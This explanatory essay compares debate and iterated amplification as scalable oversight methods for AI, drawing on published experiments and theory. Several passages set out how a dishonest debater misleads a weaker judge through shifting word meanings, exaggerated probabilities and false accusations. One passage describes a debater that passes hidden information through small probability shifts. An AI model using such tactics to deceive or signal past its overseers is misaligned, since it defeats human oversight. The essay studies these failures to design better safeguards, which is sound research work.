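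- A model that produces its answer piece by piece has to answer questions such as what the next piece should be, which can be harder than producing a whole answer.

He thought the only reason to avoid reinforcement learning was that the supervisor might not understand the model's answers well enough to reward the right ones. Since he expected to have to solve that problem anyway, he saw no benefit in avoiding reinforcement learning.

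So the missing-question objection applies most to amplification with pure imitation and human-style subquestions, a version its inventor did not expect to use in the long run. In Dai's question, too, the contrast was between imitation on one side and debate and amplification with reinforcement learning on the other.

### A preference for debate or for adversarial training?

The arguments about hidden errors support training some model to look for them, but they give much less reason to choose debate in particular. Developers can add a hostile search for errors to amplification by changing how the Questioner learns. The Answerer's copies could still answer each subquestion without defending a position on the main question. Debate gives up that independence, and the arguments about hidden errors don't show that it has to.

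There is still a practical case for debate, because the standard version already has an opponent and a reward for the whole game, while both would have to be added to amplification. One model can play both sides. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that the researcher Richard Ngo regarded debate as one type of iterated amplification. On that view, a researcher can prefer debate without rejecting amplification. Ngo liked debate because it was more specific, which tied safety to concrete research questions, and because its adversarial framing made problems easier to spot.

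An adversarial Questioner would have some of debate's difficulties. Irving and colleagues described a cycle that could occur in training. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws, but once neither is lying, they get no more practice at catching lies and forget how. Then one starts lying again and wins for a while. The same could happen to a Questioner whose Answerer has stopped making mistakes. Keeping older versions of the model as opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. Irving and colleagues did not test an adversarial Questioner, and their only debate experiment used images of handwritten digits, so theory is the only support for the claim that debate has an advantage and for the claim that an adversarial Questioner would remove it.

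### Making false accusations expensive

An opponent isn't enough if it gains as much from a false accusation as from a true one. Barnes and her colleagues at OpenAI ran into this problem when they had people play the debaters. The debaters knew a lot of physics, the judges knew little, and one debater defended a wrong answer. When the debaters could write whatever they liked, the dishonest one could dodge a criticism, claim that it was about something else, or say that the real mistake was in the other argument. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a judge who doesn't understand the problem can't tell which accusation to pursue. Barnes told Filan that even a very careful reader would have this trouble.

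Debaters often know where the errors are. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes rules that use this knowledge. In each round, the debaters state claims and may object to the other side's claims, and the next round covers only one of the disputed points. At first, the rules picked a debater at random to choose that point. But the dishonest debater could then return to the same question whenever it got to choose, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand. Barnes worried about endless draws as much as dishonest wins, because a method that mostly produces draws is useless.

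Their solution was to let debaters give up a little of their score to choose the next point. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one is picked at random to choose, and if neither is, the debate ends.

This favours honesty. Suppose that a win earns 100 points and each choice deducts 5. An honest debater who knows where the false leaf is loses 15 points over three choices, wins 100, and finishes 85 ahead. A dishonest debater who attacks a correct argument can make the same three choices but will find no false leaf at the end, so repeated attacks only lose it points.

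The charge has the same effect on an honest debater who knows there is an error but not where. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the path, it would give up 15 points for an expected return of a tenth of a point. It does better to keep its points, and if the other side does the same, the debate ends before the judge has seen the error. The rule makes debaters use what they know about where an error is, but it can't give them that knowledge. Developers could charge an adversarial Questioner in the same way, to stop it from wasting the person's time on answers it has no reason to doubt.

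Another rule covers arguments in which every claim is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. The honest debater would have nothing to attack if it could only dispute individual claims, so each round also includes the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can choose to pursue that question and explain what is misleading. Such arguments correspond to an amplification tree that is missing the important subquestion.

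Debate needs a further rule for uncertain claims, because debaters trained only to win learn to exaggerate. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. The claim will turn out true 98 per cent of the time, and the dishonest debater will then look slightly better. Barnes and Christiano therefore score the stated probabilities so that the dishonest debater gains very little when the claim is true and loses heavily when it is false.

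Dai had raised a related problem in 2018 that scoring alone doesn't obviously solve. Even if Alice is honest and well calibrated, some of her estimates will be too high. Bob can examine half of her points, spend twice as long on each as she did, and attack the one where she was most overconfident. This puts answers that rest on many weak pieces of evidence at a disadvantage, since Bob can always attack the weakest piece, even though a real error there is little evidence that the whole answer is wrong. Christiano was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could fix this. He suggested training a model to predict how a debate on each subquestion would turn out, much as amplification trains a model to predict answers, so that the result would not depend on the one point Bob had picked.

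### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes was most pleased with the rule that deals with ambiguity. In one physics problem, the debaters have to say what happens to the water level when floating icebergs with different things inside them melt. The dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air bubble inside it in one part of the argument and only the ice in another, which changed how much water the iceberg displaced. The judge saw one small part of the argument at a time, and in each part the convenient meaning looked natural.

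In general, the dishonest debater claims X and also claims that X implies its answer. If the honest debater challenges X, the dishonest debater says X meant something weak and easy to defend. If the honest debater challenges the implication, the dishonest debater says X meant something stronger. Whichever claim the honest debater pursues, the flaw is then in the other.

Barnes first thought of making the debaters start by writing down every claim they might need. This was hopeless because an opponent could ask about far more things than anyone could list. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, and she suggested asking a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

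In cross-examination, the system saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement, so the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. In the iceberg debate, the opponent asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air bubble. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't choose whichever meaning defends the part of the argument now under attack. If it answers at random, the opponent asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction. If it always gives the same answer, the opponent attacks the part of the argument that fails under that meaning. The opponent can often predict the answer, because both debaters are copies of one model and may share activations.

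Barnes and Christiano write that cross-examination also expands the class of problems debate can solve in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

A saved copy is much like a copy of the model in amplification, which answers one subquestion without knowing what would help win the main argument. Irving and colleagues had considered going further and having a separate agent make each statement, so that no agent would have to defend a lie told by an earlier one. But the judge would then have to rate individual statements, which may be much harder than picking the winner. In Go, for example, an amateur can see who won without knowing which moves were mistakes.

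Amplification needs cross-examination less than debate does, because its copies have no reason to change what they mean. But they can still misunderstand each other. One copy may take "the iceberg" to include the air bubble while another does not, and the person who combines their answers may not notice. A Questioner trained as an opponent would have a reason to ask whether they mean the same thing.

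## Does debate need less human time?

Debate needs far fewer people than amplification in experiments where people play the models. The saving is less certain in training, because people don't have to fill in the whole tree of subquestions for amplification either. Theorists have shown that a judge can settle a very long debate by checking a tiny part of it, provided the opponent plays well and the judge's own answers can be trusted.

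"Human time" can mean the number of judgements people make for each training example, the amount they read for each judgement, or the number of people an experiment needs. Debate may reduce one of these without reducing the others.

### What a deeper tree costs

Choosing among 1,024 holiday destinations takes one comparison in a debate and 1,023 in a ten-level amplification tree, which seems to favour debate heavily. Irving and colleagues concluded from examples like this that a shallow debate can do more than a shallow amplification tree.

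But the person doesn't have to make all 1,023 comparisons, because the model learns to make most of them. In the first cycle of training, the person compares two places, and the model learns to choose between two. In the next cycle there are four places. The person asks one copy of the model for the better of the first two, asks another copy for the better of the other two, and compares the winners. The model then learns to choose among four, and after ten cycles it can choose among 1,024. The person makes one comparison for each training example, just as the judge does in a debate.

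The depth does have other drawbacks. The model needs ten cycles of training, and its mistakes carry over from one cycle to the next. If one comparison in 100 goes wrong at random, the best destination has about a 90 per cent chance of winning all ten of its comparisons, compared with 99 per cent for the single comparison in a debate.

But training rewards Bob for finding a destination that the judge would wrongly prefer to the best one. If the judge would make that mistake for one destination in 100, Bob has about ten to find among the 1,023 alternatives. In the tree, the best destination faces only ten rivals. This protects it less than the number suggests, because a place that looks better than it is may keep winning until it meets the best one. In a longer debate, Alice could explain what is wrong with Bob's choice, but the judge would have more to read.

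Debate's advantage in depth also depends on the question. Bob can refute the claim that a destination is the best by naming one better place, but no single measurement refutes a claim about an average. Irving and colleagues point out that debaters arguing about the mean of a large data set have to keep splitting the set until they disagree about one number. With 1,024 measurements, that takes ten splits, the same depth as amplification. The debaters also have to compute the mean of each subset and describe the subset in a way the judge understands.

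### Training a stand-in for the person

In both methods, a trained model can replace the person most of the time. Irving and colleagues expected a model that predicts verdicts to need less training data than the debaters, because they assumed judging a debate is easier than debating. Developers can test the model by showing the same debates to people and comparing the verdicts. Barnes told Filan that imitating a person who judges part of a transcript is probably much easier than answering the original question.

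In amplification, H′ has to learn to write subquestions as well as to combine the answers. Demonstrating this takes a person more work than picking the winner of a debate, so each session probably takes longer. But the session also gives the model more to learn from, because it records which subquestions the person asked and how they combined the answers, whereas a verdict records only who won. Debate could therefore need less human time per example but more in total, if the model needs many more examples. Neither 2018 paper measured how many hours of human work the two methods need for the same task.

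### Checking one step of a long argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives a guarantee about the number of human judgements. One of its examples is a model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage has to be right, because a misplaced comma can cost millions, but paying an expert to read each draft in full would make training far too expensive.

The theory represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions such as whether a clause is clear. The debaters predict its answers from what they have learned about people. Only the judge asks real people, so the human cost of training on one debate is the number of questions the judge asks. In the simplest version with cross-examination, the debate has three steps:

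1. Alice writes out her whole chain of reasoning, including the answer a person would give wherever the reasoning depends on human judgement.
2. Bob either accepts the reasoning or points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, and asks a person about it if it depends on human judgement.

Suppose the reasoning has T steps and each question to a person has length l. The costs are then

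- O(T log T) computing time for the honest debater;
- O(l log T) computing time for the judge;
- O(1) human judgements.

The notation O(...) means "at most in proportion to", so O(1) means that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The debate is doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts in a reasonable time, whereas the honest debater in the 2018 theory might have needed exponentially many steps. In a doubly efficient debate, the honest debater can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

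A person in amplification also does a fixed amount of work for each training example, however large the tree. But in this kind of debate, a fixed amount of human work is enough to let an honest debater win a dispute about the whole argument, while the person in amplification has to rely on subanswers that may be unchecked.

The guarantee becomes much weaker when people disagree. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice reviews the published studies. She leaves one out and says there is a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a group of human raters whether they see a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 75 per cent.

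The number of judgements now grows with K², where K measures how far small changes in people's answers can shift the conclusion. If the chance of a "yes" to each question changes by at most δ, the chance that the final answer is "yes" changes by at most Kδ. In the tree with 1,000 leaves, where one false leaf overturns the answer at the top, K is about 1,000. If people's chance of approving each leaf drops from 100 to 99.9 per cent, their chance of approving all 1,000 drops to 37 per cent. K² is then about a million, so asking people about every leaf would take fewer judgements. The protocol saves human judgements on long arguments only if K stays well below the square root of T.

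Even when K is small, the constant is enormous. The published protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and takes

192 d² log 100

samples of human judgement to settle an objection. For K = 1, that is about 20 million. The number is so large because the judge checks Alice's stated probability to within one part in 600. The theorists needed constants that made a proof work, and a practical version would presumably accept a rougher check. But "a constant number of judgements" means only that the number doesn't grow. It may still be more than anybody could afford.

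The result also covers only arguments that people could have checked in full given enough time. Savings of this kind may not always require an opponent. The classical theorems about a single untrusted prover, such as IP = PSPACE, fail in general when the computation consults a black-box oracle, which was one reason to use two competing debaters. But *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents doubly-efficient protocols with a single prover for computations that consult an oracle.

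### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count what the judge reads. They take a yes-or-no question f about an input of n bits, and let two debaters write a transcript. The debate query complexity of the question, DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits that a judge needs to read, from the input and the transcript together, in a debate that the debater on the correct side can always win. Their main theorem is

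PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

The class on the left is PSPACE, except that the computer also gets a polynomially long hint that depends only on the input length n. By the theorem, these are exactly the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n. So any problem that debate can settle efficiently can be settled by a debate in which the judge reads very little.

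To see why, take an ordinary debate in which the judge reads everything and then runs a computation to decide who won. This computation can be laid out as a circuit of m gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice now does the judge's work as well, and writes down the output of every gate. Bob points to a gate where he says she made a mistake. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ m bits, and then reads the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

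log₂ m + 3

bits. An efficient judge's circuit has only polynomially many gates, so this total grows in proportion to log n. (Bob can also point to the final output if Alice's own working shows that he won.)

The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions across all possible runs. If each of the n input bits can affect the answer, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so ℓ is at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose bits at random and be wrong a third of the time lowers this minimum by only three bits.

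Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. Twenty is the minimum, and the theorem allows a multiple of it. In their construction, the judge reads about 43 bits if the judge's circuit has n² gates, and about 63 if it has n³. Even a slow judge would have very little to read in either case.

Bits are a poor measure of human time, however. A single bit might be the output of gate number 411,307, which means nothing to a person on its own. To judge one step of an ordinary argument, a person has to know what its words mean. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, where Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 and Bob says the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. The judge may not know most of the terms in either claim, so the debate has to continue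 until it reaches an inference the judge can check without understanding them. Irving and colleagues were not sure people could do this reliably. They also considered a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge loses nothing important, but they thought a real person might make more mistakes.

The theorem moves much of the work from the judge to the debaters. It sets no limit on the debaters' computing power, and its count of the judge's work leaves out the parts of the transcript the judge doesn't read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether that count stays as low when the debaters' computing power is limited, and whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

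The judge also depends heavily on Bob because the judge reads so little. If Alice has made a mistake at one gate and Bob points to another, the judge checks a correct gate and rules for Alice. Developers would need some human time to check whether Bob plays well, for instance by having experts look for mistakes he missed, and neither theorem includes that time.

The judge's answers matter just as much. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* allows for random variation in people's answers, but doesn't settle what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions. Bob could lead every debate to one of those questions. Real judges make systematic errors, as the title of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) suggests.

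Even when the verdict is correct, the winning debater may have chosen its arguments to serve another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater that does this while staying honest enough to satisfy the judge. In the doubly-efficient protocol, Alice can slightly shift each probability she states without losing, and use the shifts to tell the judge something about an unrelated question. Each shift conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for shifts that persist over several rounds, which limits what Alice can do undetected but gives the judge more work.

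### Three people or thirty

Debate has a much clearer advantage in experiments that use people to find out how a method would behave. Barnes gave Filan the example of a tree with 30 nodes. Each person is supposed to know only their own subquestion, and someone who answered two would remember the first while working on the second, so the experiment needs 30 people. A debate needs two debaters and a judge. Barnes thought experiments with trees were possible but much harder to organise.

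She had worked on debate herself. In the second half of 2019, she and her colleagues ran physics debates at OpenAI, using problems from the book *Thinking Physics* that need little mathematics but confuse most people. At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers hired through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, and to compare the accuracy of their verdicts with two baselines. The first was how often the workers got the answer right before reading anything, and the second was how often they did after reading a single explanation, which might defend either the right answer or a wrong one.

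The team gave up this plan because it worried that workers would rush through the task to earn more. It instead tried smarter, more motivated judges who could question the debaters. Some judges spent about an hour on a debate, but the results were still unreliable. A free-form debate could therefore take a lot of a good judge's time without producing a reliable verdict.

The team then set a target for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. The researchers mostly tested new rules on themselves. They looked for a dishonest strategy that worked, changed the rules to stop it, such as by adding cross-examination, and tried again. In one debate, about which of two pipes would squirt water farther, Barnes played both sides. In their 2020 follow-up, Barnes and Christiano thank four people who took part in many debates, along with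 a small number of contractors.

Ought, a research organisation, worked on the tree side. It studied what it called factored cognition, which means splitting a complex task among people who each see only a small part of it. By July 2018, it had run only informal tests in which one person did the whole breakdown (Ought, 2018). It wanted to know how much harder the work becomes when people are isolated from one another, and planned a first test with about five participants and a manager to hand out the tasks. It put off larger experiments until it had software that could reuse earlier answers automatically.

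By October 2019 more than 60 people were together working over 150 hours a week on Ought's experiments, and judges could read no more than 650 characters. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) also describes a change in the participants' task, from breaking down problems and solving them to breaking down the job of evaluating an expert's work. This is closer to what a debate judge does, because someone else has already produced the answer and the argument for it.

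Ought (2020) then published results for short, structured arguments about movie reviews. Each argument was a tree, with a main claim at the root and supporting claims below it. When participants evaluated the main claim without the supporting claims, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. They did better than chance, across a range of settings, when they evaluated trees with one or two levels of support. Ought concluded that evaluation in small steps can separate some valid arguments from invalid ones. It called the analysis exploratory and warned that the experiment had methodological limitations.

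The two programmes don't show which method works better, because neither group tried the other's method on its own questions. The tasks also differed. In OpenAI's debates, one debater tried to mislead the judge about physics, while Ought's participants assessed ready-made arguments about films. Ought's trees did help people tell true claims from false ones, whereas OpenAI's early debates mostly exposed ways to cheat. But a handful of people at OpenAI could find a flaw in the rules, change them and play again, while Ought had to recruit dozens of participants and build software to manage them.

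That was a good practical reason to study debate in 2019, when language models could not yet play either part well. It is much weaker now, because 30 copies of a language model can fill a tree of 30 nodes, with each copy given only its own subquestion.

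## What happened when amplification was tried on language models?

Researchers tried parts of iterated amplification on language models, but the best-known experiments each left out something essential to the method. The models could split tasks and do the pieces reasonably well, but mistakes in the pieces carried into the final answers. Some of the OpenAI researchers who had tried this on whole books then trained models to write critiques, which fitted more easily into their existing training methods. The experiments don't show that amplification fails, because researchers seldom tried it in the form its inventors described.

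### Toy problems

Christiano and colleagues ran the five experiments in the 2018 amplification paper on small neural networks trained from scratch, not on pretrained language models. The problems had exact answers, and included the permutation task and finding the distance between two points in a graph.

In another task, a function f gives −1, 0 or 1 for every string of six binary digits. The model has to add up f over all the strings that match a pattern such as 0??1??, where each question mark can be 0 or 1. Sixteen strings match this pattern. A hand-written algorithm splits the question by replacing the first question mark with 0 for one copy of the model and with 1 for another, then adding their two answers. After four such splits, no question marks are left and the algorithm can look up the value of f.

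Some tasks could not be split so neatly. To find the first step on the shortest path between two points, the algorithm takes the model's current best guess, compares it with either a second guess or a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever seems closer to the destination. Christiano had suggested the same method to Dai for codebreaking.

The splitting algorithm had to answer between 6,000 and 24,000 queries, depending on the task. Christiano and colleagues also compared amplification with supervised learning from correct answers. Amplification learned almost as quickly, but used about twice as much computing power per question because it had to generate its own training answers. They counted this result as a success, since amplification is meant for tasks where nobody can supply the correct answers.

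Errors built up slightly even in these experiments. A team answering questions at one level was a little less accurate than the single model was on questions one level down, because the team needed several subanswers to all be correct.

### Summarising whole books

OpenAI's alignment team, which Christiano and Leike managed, later tried the idea on a task that people really do. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 models to summarise novels. They described their method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task:

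1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens (words or parts of words), which gives about 200 passages for an average book.
2. The model summarises each passage.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result.
4. This continues until one summary covers the whole book, usually after four rounds of summarising.

People gave feedback on individual pieces, writing summaries of some for the model to copy and choosing the better of two model-written summaries for others. They judged each summary only against the text the model had summarized. Above the lowest level, that text was a set of other summaries rather than the book.

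This saved raters a lot of time. They took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as they needed for one piece.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the models had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and scored the other summaries out of 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15 per cent scored 5. These scores were within the range for human summaries, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse and often read like a list of events.

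Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because they accumulated errors from every level. A detail appears in the whole-book summary only if all four rounds of summarising keep it. If each round keeps 80 per cent of the important details, only 41 per cent remain.

False statements can also pass from lower summaries into higher ones. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only a short passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Someone judging the next summary up would see a plausible marriage proposal and have no reason to doubt it. This is a real case of the buried error in the thousand-leaf tree. A debater who had read the chapter could have caught the mistake by quoting the surrounding text.

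Wu and colleagues suggested a remedy without an opponent, in which raters go back to the book when the summaries are confusing or contradict one another. They didn't try it, partly because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. It would not have helped much with the marriage proposal, because that summary didn't look confusing.

Training on the upper levels was also difficult. A model that trained on only the first group of passages and the summary that combined them did about as well as one that trained on whole books. The last model trained on whole books was noticeably worse than the previous one. Wu and colleagues suspected that poor lower-level summaries made the training signal worse, because raters agreed less when the text they read was incoherent. But they had not tuned the largest models' training settings and couldn't rule out a bug.

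Their project also left out distillation in the sense of the 2018 paper. The model learned to summarise each piece of a book, but not to go straight from the book to its summary. That would have required reading the whole book at once, which GPT-3 could not do. Later models can read a whole novel at once, which largely removes this obstacle but also removes much of the reason for splitting up a novel.

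### Asking a model to split the question

Language models later became good enough to split questions when given instructions and a few examples, and Ought moved from experiments with people to experiments with models. It released software for programs that divide a task among many calls to a language model, and worked on a method in which a person helps decide how the model splits the task.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how splitting a question into simpler ones affects a model's answers. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets, covering elementary science, common misconceptions and facts that take several steps to work out. One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model, which shared its base model with Claude 1.3, broke this into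 questions about when each band formed and then compared the dates.

"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" compared three ways for a language model to reason. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step before it answers. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them in a single context, where it can still see the original question. In factored decomposition, a separate copy of the model answers each subquestion without seeing the original question, as in amplification.

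| Method | Correct answers | Final answers that changed after researchers added a mistake to the reasoning | Loss of accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Using separate copies of the model to answer subquestions made it less accurate but harder to mislead. A copy asked when Paramore formed can't be swayed by a user's remark about which answer looks right, because it never sees the remark. This supports one of the arguments for amplification, that a copy that isn't trying to answer the main question will give a more independent answer. The final answer also depended more on the written reasoning. Adding a mistake to the subanswers changed the final answer in a third of cases, compared with about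 a tenth for chain of thought.

However, the separate copies sometimes lacked context. Some of the model's subquestions couldn't be answered without the original question, and the model sometimes asked the same one again. The book model had a similar problem when it mistook a dance for a marriage proposal.

Amplification may also have seemed unattractive in 2023 because chain of thought improved accuracy more than factored decomposition did. Amplification needs a team of copies that does better than one copy answering alone. When the model saw examples but answered without any reasoning, it was right 79.7 per cent of the time. Factored decomposition raised this by 2.1 percentage points, so a model trained to copy the team would have had something to learn. But chain of thought raised it by 6.3 points with a single copy. For these questions, a developer who wanted better answers to train on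 would have done better to use chain of thought.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues did no training, and they were unsure whether training a model to split questions would remove the loss of accuracy. The questions also had known answers that people could check, so the experiment measured only how much splitting reduces accuracy on easy questions.

### Training models to write critiques

Less than a year after the book paper, three of its seven authors published work on a different kind of help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in short summaries that answered questions about a text, such as what its setting was. One summary said that a story took place in a medieval kingdom. The critique said it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in a video game, which a reader could confirm from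 the story's last words, "Minecraft Steve".

The researchers asked people to write as many criticisms of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others could use or edit up to eight critiques written by the model. People with this help found about 50 per cent more flaws, without taking much longer.

More criticisms are useful only if they are right, so Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time on their own and 45 per cent of the time with help. The people who wrote the summaries also judged whether the other criticisms were valid. They accepted 73 per cent of those written without help and 71 per cent of those written with it.

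So the model hardly changed the proportion of false alarms, but it increased their number because people made more criticisms. The average number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4.

The models may also have detected flaws that they didn't describe. Saunders and colleagues compared the models' ability to write critiques with their ability to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary had a flaw. They found no clear sign that critiques were catching up as models got larger. An opponent in a debate could likewise detect that an answer is wrong without managing to explain why.

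OpenAI next tried critiques on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, describe each bug, and check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques they would rate highly.

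CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Raters preferred critiques written by models to critiques written by people in 63 per cent of cases when the code contained a model's own mistakes, and in over 80 per cent when it contained inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues did not claim that CriticGPT was better than the best human reviewers. The contractors made fewer comments than the model, and sometimes didn't know the programming library the code used.

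CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false alarms and trivial complaints. To control this, the researchers generated 28 possible critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

r + λn,

where r is the predicted human rating, n is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ sets how much to favour longer critiques. A higher λ makes the critic more thorough, but also more likely to accuse correct code.

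People could filter out some of the false alarms. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they often deleted comments but less often added new ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The human reviewers therefore helped mainly by rejecting bad criticisms, as a judge does in a debate.

### Why critiques were easier to train

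A critic needs only a question and an answer to comment on. Saunders and colleagues assumed nothing else about the task, so developers don't have to work out how to split it first. The program that cut books into passages doesn't help with a legal question or a piece of code. CriticGPT, by contrast, was trained mainly on code but also found errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated "flawless", even though most of those tasks did not involve code.

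Ordinary RLHF can also train a model to write critiques. OpenAI already used RLHF to train ChatGPT, so McAleese and colleagues could use the same process, including a second model that predicts human ratings, and work with many of the same people.

Amplification can also use reinforcement learning from human preferences, as the book project did. Wu and colleagues found that people could compare summaries about three times as fast as they could write them. Once they had enough written summaries, comparisons also improved the model more than additional written summaries did for the same amount of human work. But they had to train the lower levels before the upper ones, and whenever the model changed, so did the summaries that the level above worked from. A critique, by contrast, adds a single step, and researchers can plant an error to test whether the critic finds it.

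CriticGPT's reward depended on human ratings of its critiques, not on beating the model that wrote the code. OpenAI had therefore moved away from elaborate task splitting without choosing debate in the strict sense, which requires an opponent.

### How much of amplification did anyone try?

According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), iterated amplification is one of several methods that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks. The paper first appeared in October 2025, but this statement is in a revised version that cites work from 2026. Whether it is right depends on what counts as amplification. Wu and colleagues summarised novels, which is a realistic task, and regarded their method as a form of amplification. But their method lacked parts of the original proposal, as did the other experiments.

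| Experiment | Used a pretrained language model | A person or model decided how to split the task | One model learned to do the whole task alone | Hard for people to check unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problems, 2018 | No | No, an algorithm did | Yes | No |
| Book summaries, 2021 | Yes | No, a program did | No | Partly, since checking took a day or more of reading |
| Multiple-choice questions, 2023 | Yes | Yes, the model did | No | No |

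Researchers have tried the missing pieces separately. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Snell and colleagues in which a model answered questions by splitting them into parts, then learned to give the improved answers directly, which is amplification's distillation step. But testing the pieces separately doesn't show what happens over many cycles, when a model helps produce its own training answers and its mistakes can build up.

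Splitting tasks has become a normal part of some systems. Jain and colleagues trained a model to check sentences written by Google's Gemini. It divides each sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and rates the sentence accurate only if every claim is. For the sentence "Strawberries are a good source of vitamin C", it would check that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is large enough to matter. On 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual human raters. These figures don't separate the benefit of splitting from that of the web searches, but they show that a model that splits its task can work well on a realistic problem. The system isn't amplification, because it doesn't repeatedly train on the answers of a team of its own copies.

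The book project comes closest to a negative result, since training on the upper levels brought no improvement. That is weak evidence against amplification today, because GPT-3 could read only a short amount of text at once, the settings weren't tuned and there may have been a bug. A fairer test would start with questions whose answers the researchers know but the person supervising the model can't check. The researchers would train a current model through several cycles and see whether its accuracy kept rising or its errors built up.

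Amplification was not particularly hard to study with language models. Radhakrishnan and colleagues got a model to both write and answer subquestions by showing it 14 worked examples, with no further training. The bigger problem was probably that splitting questions up offered little immediate benefit. In 2023, chain of thought gave more accurate answers with less effort, and developers who wanted better human feedback could add a critic to their existing training process.

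## Does debate help a weaker judge?

Debate often helps a weaker judge, but not reliably. The clearest gains come when the debaters can read a text hidden from the judge. When nothing is hidden, debate tends to help if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. In a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, training by debate kept a model from learning to fool its judge, but only after researchers limited how much the critic could write. Researchers have compared debate with several simpler arrangements, but none of the experiments below compares it with iterated amplification.

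### What debate has to beat

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only on questions whose answers they already know, so they need a judge who doesn't know the answers. They usually create this information asymmetry by letting only the debaters read a text. Julian Michael, who worked on several of these experiments at New York University, described the set-up in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024). The questions are about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and each has two possible answers. The debaters can show the judge quotations from the story, which the system certifies as genuine.

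Michael's group introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. A single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. Michael treats this as a stand-in for RLHF, which also has no opponent.

Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat. Suppose a judge believes the consultant 90 per cent of the time, whichever answer the consultant defends. If the consultant defends the correct answer in half the cases, the judge is right in 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others, which averages to 50 per cent, no better than chance. A judge in a debate hears a case for each answer and can't believe both. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that beating consultancy only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the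 time.

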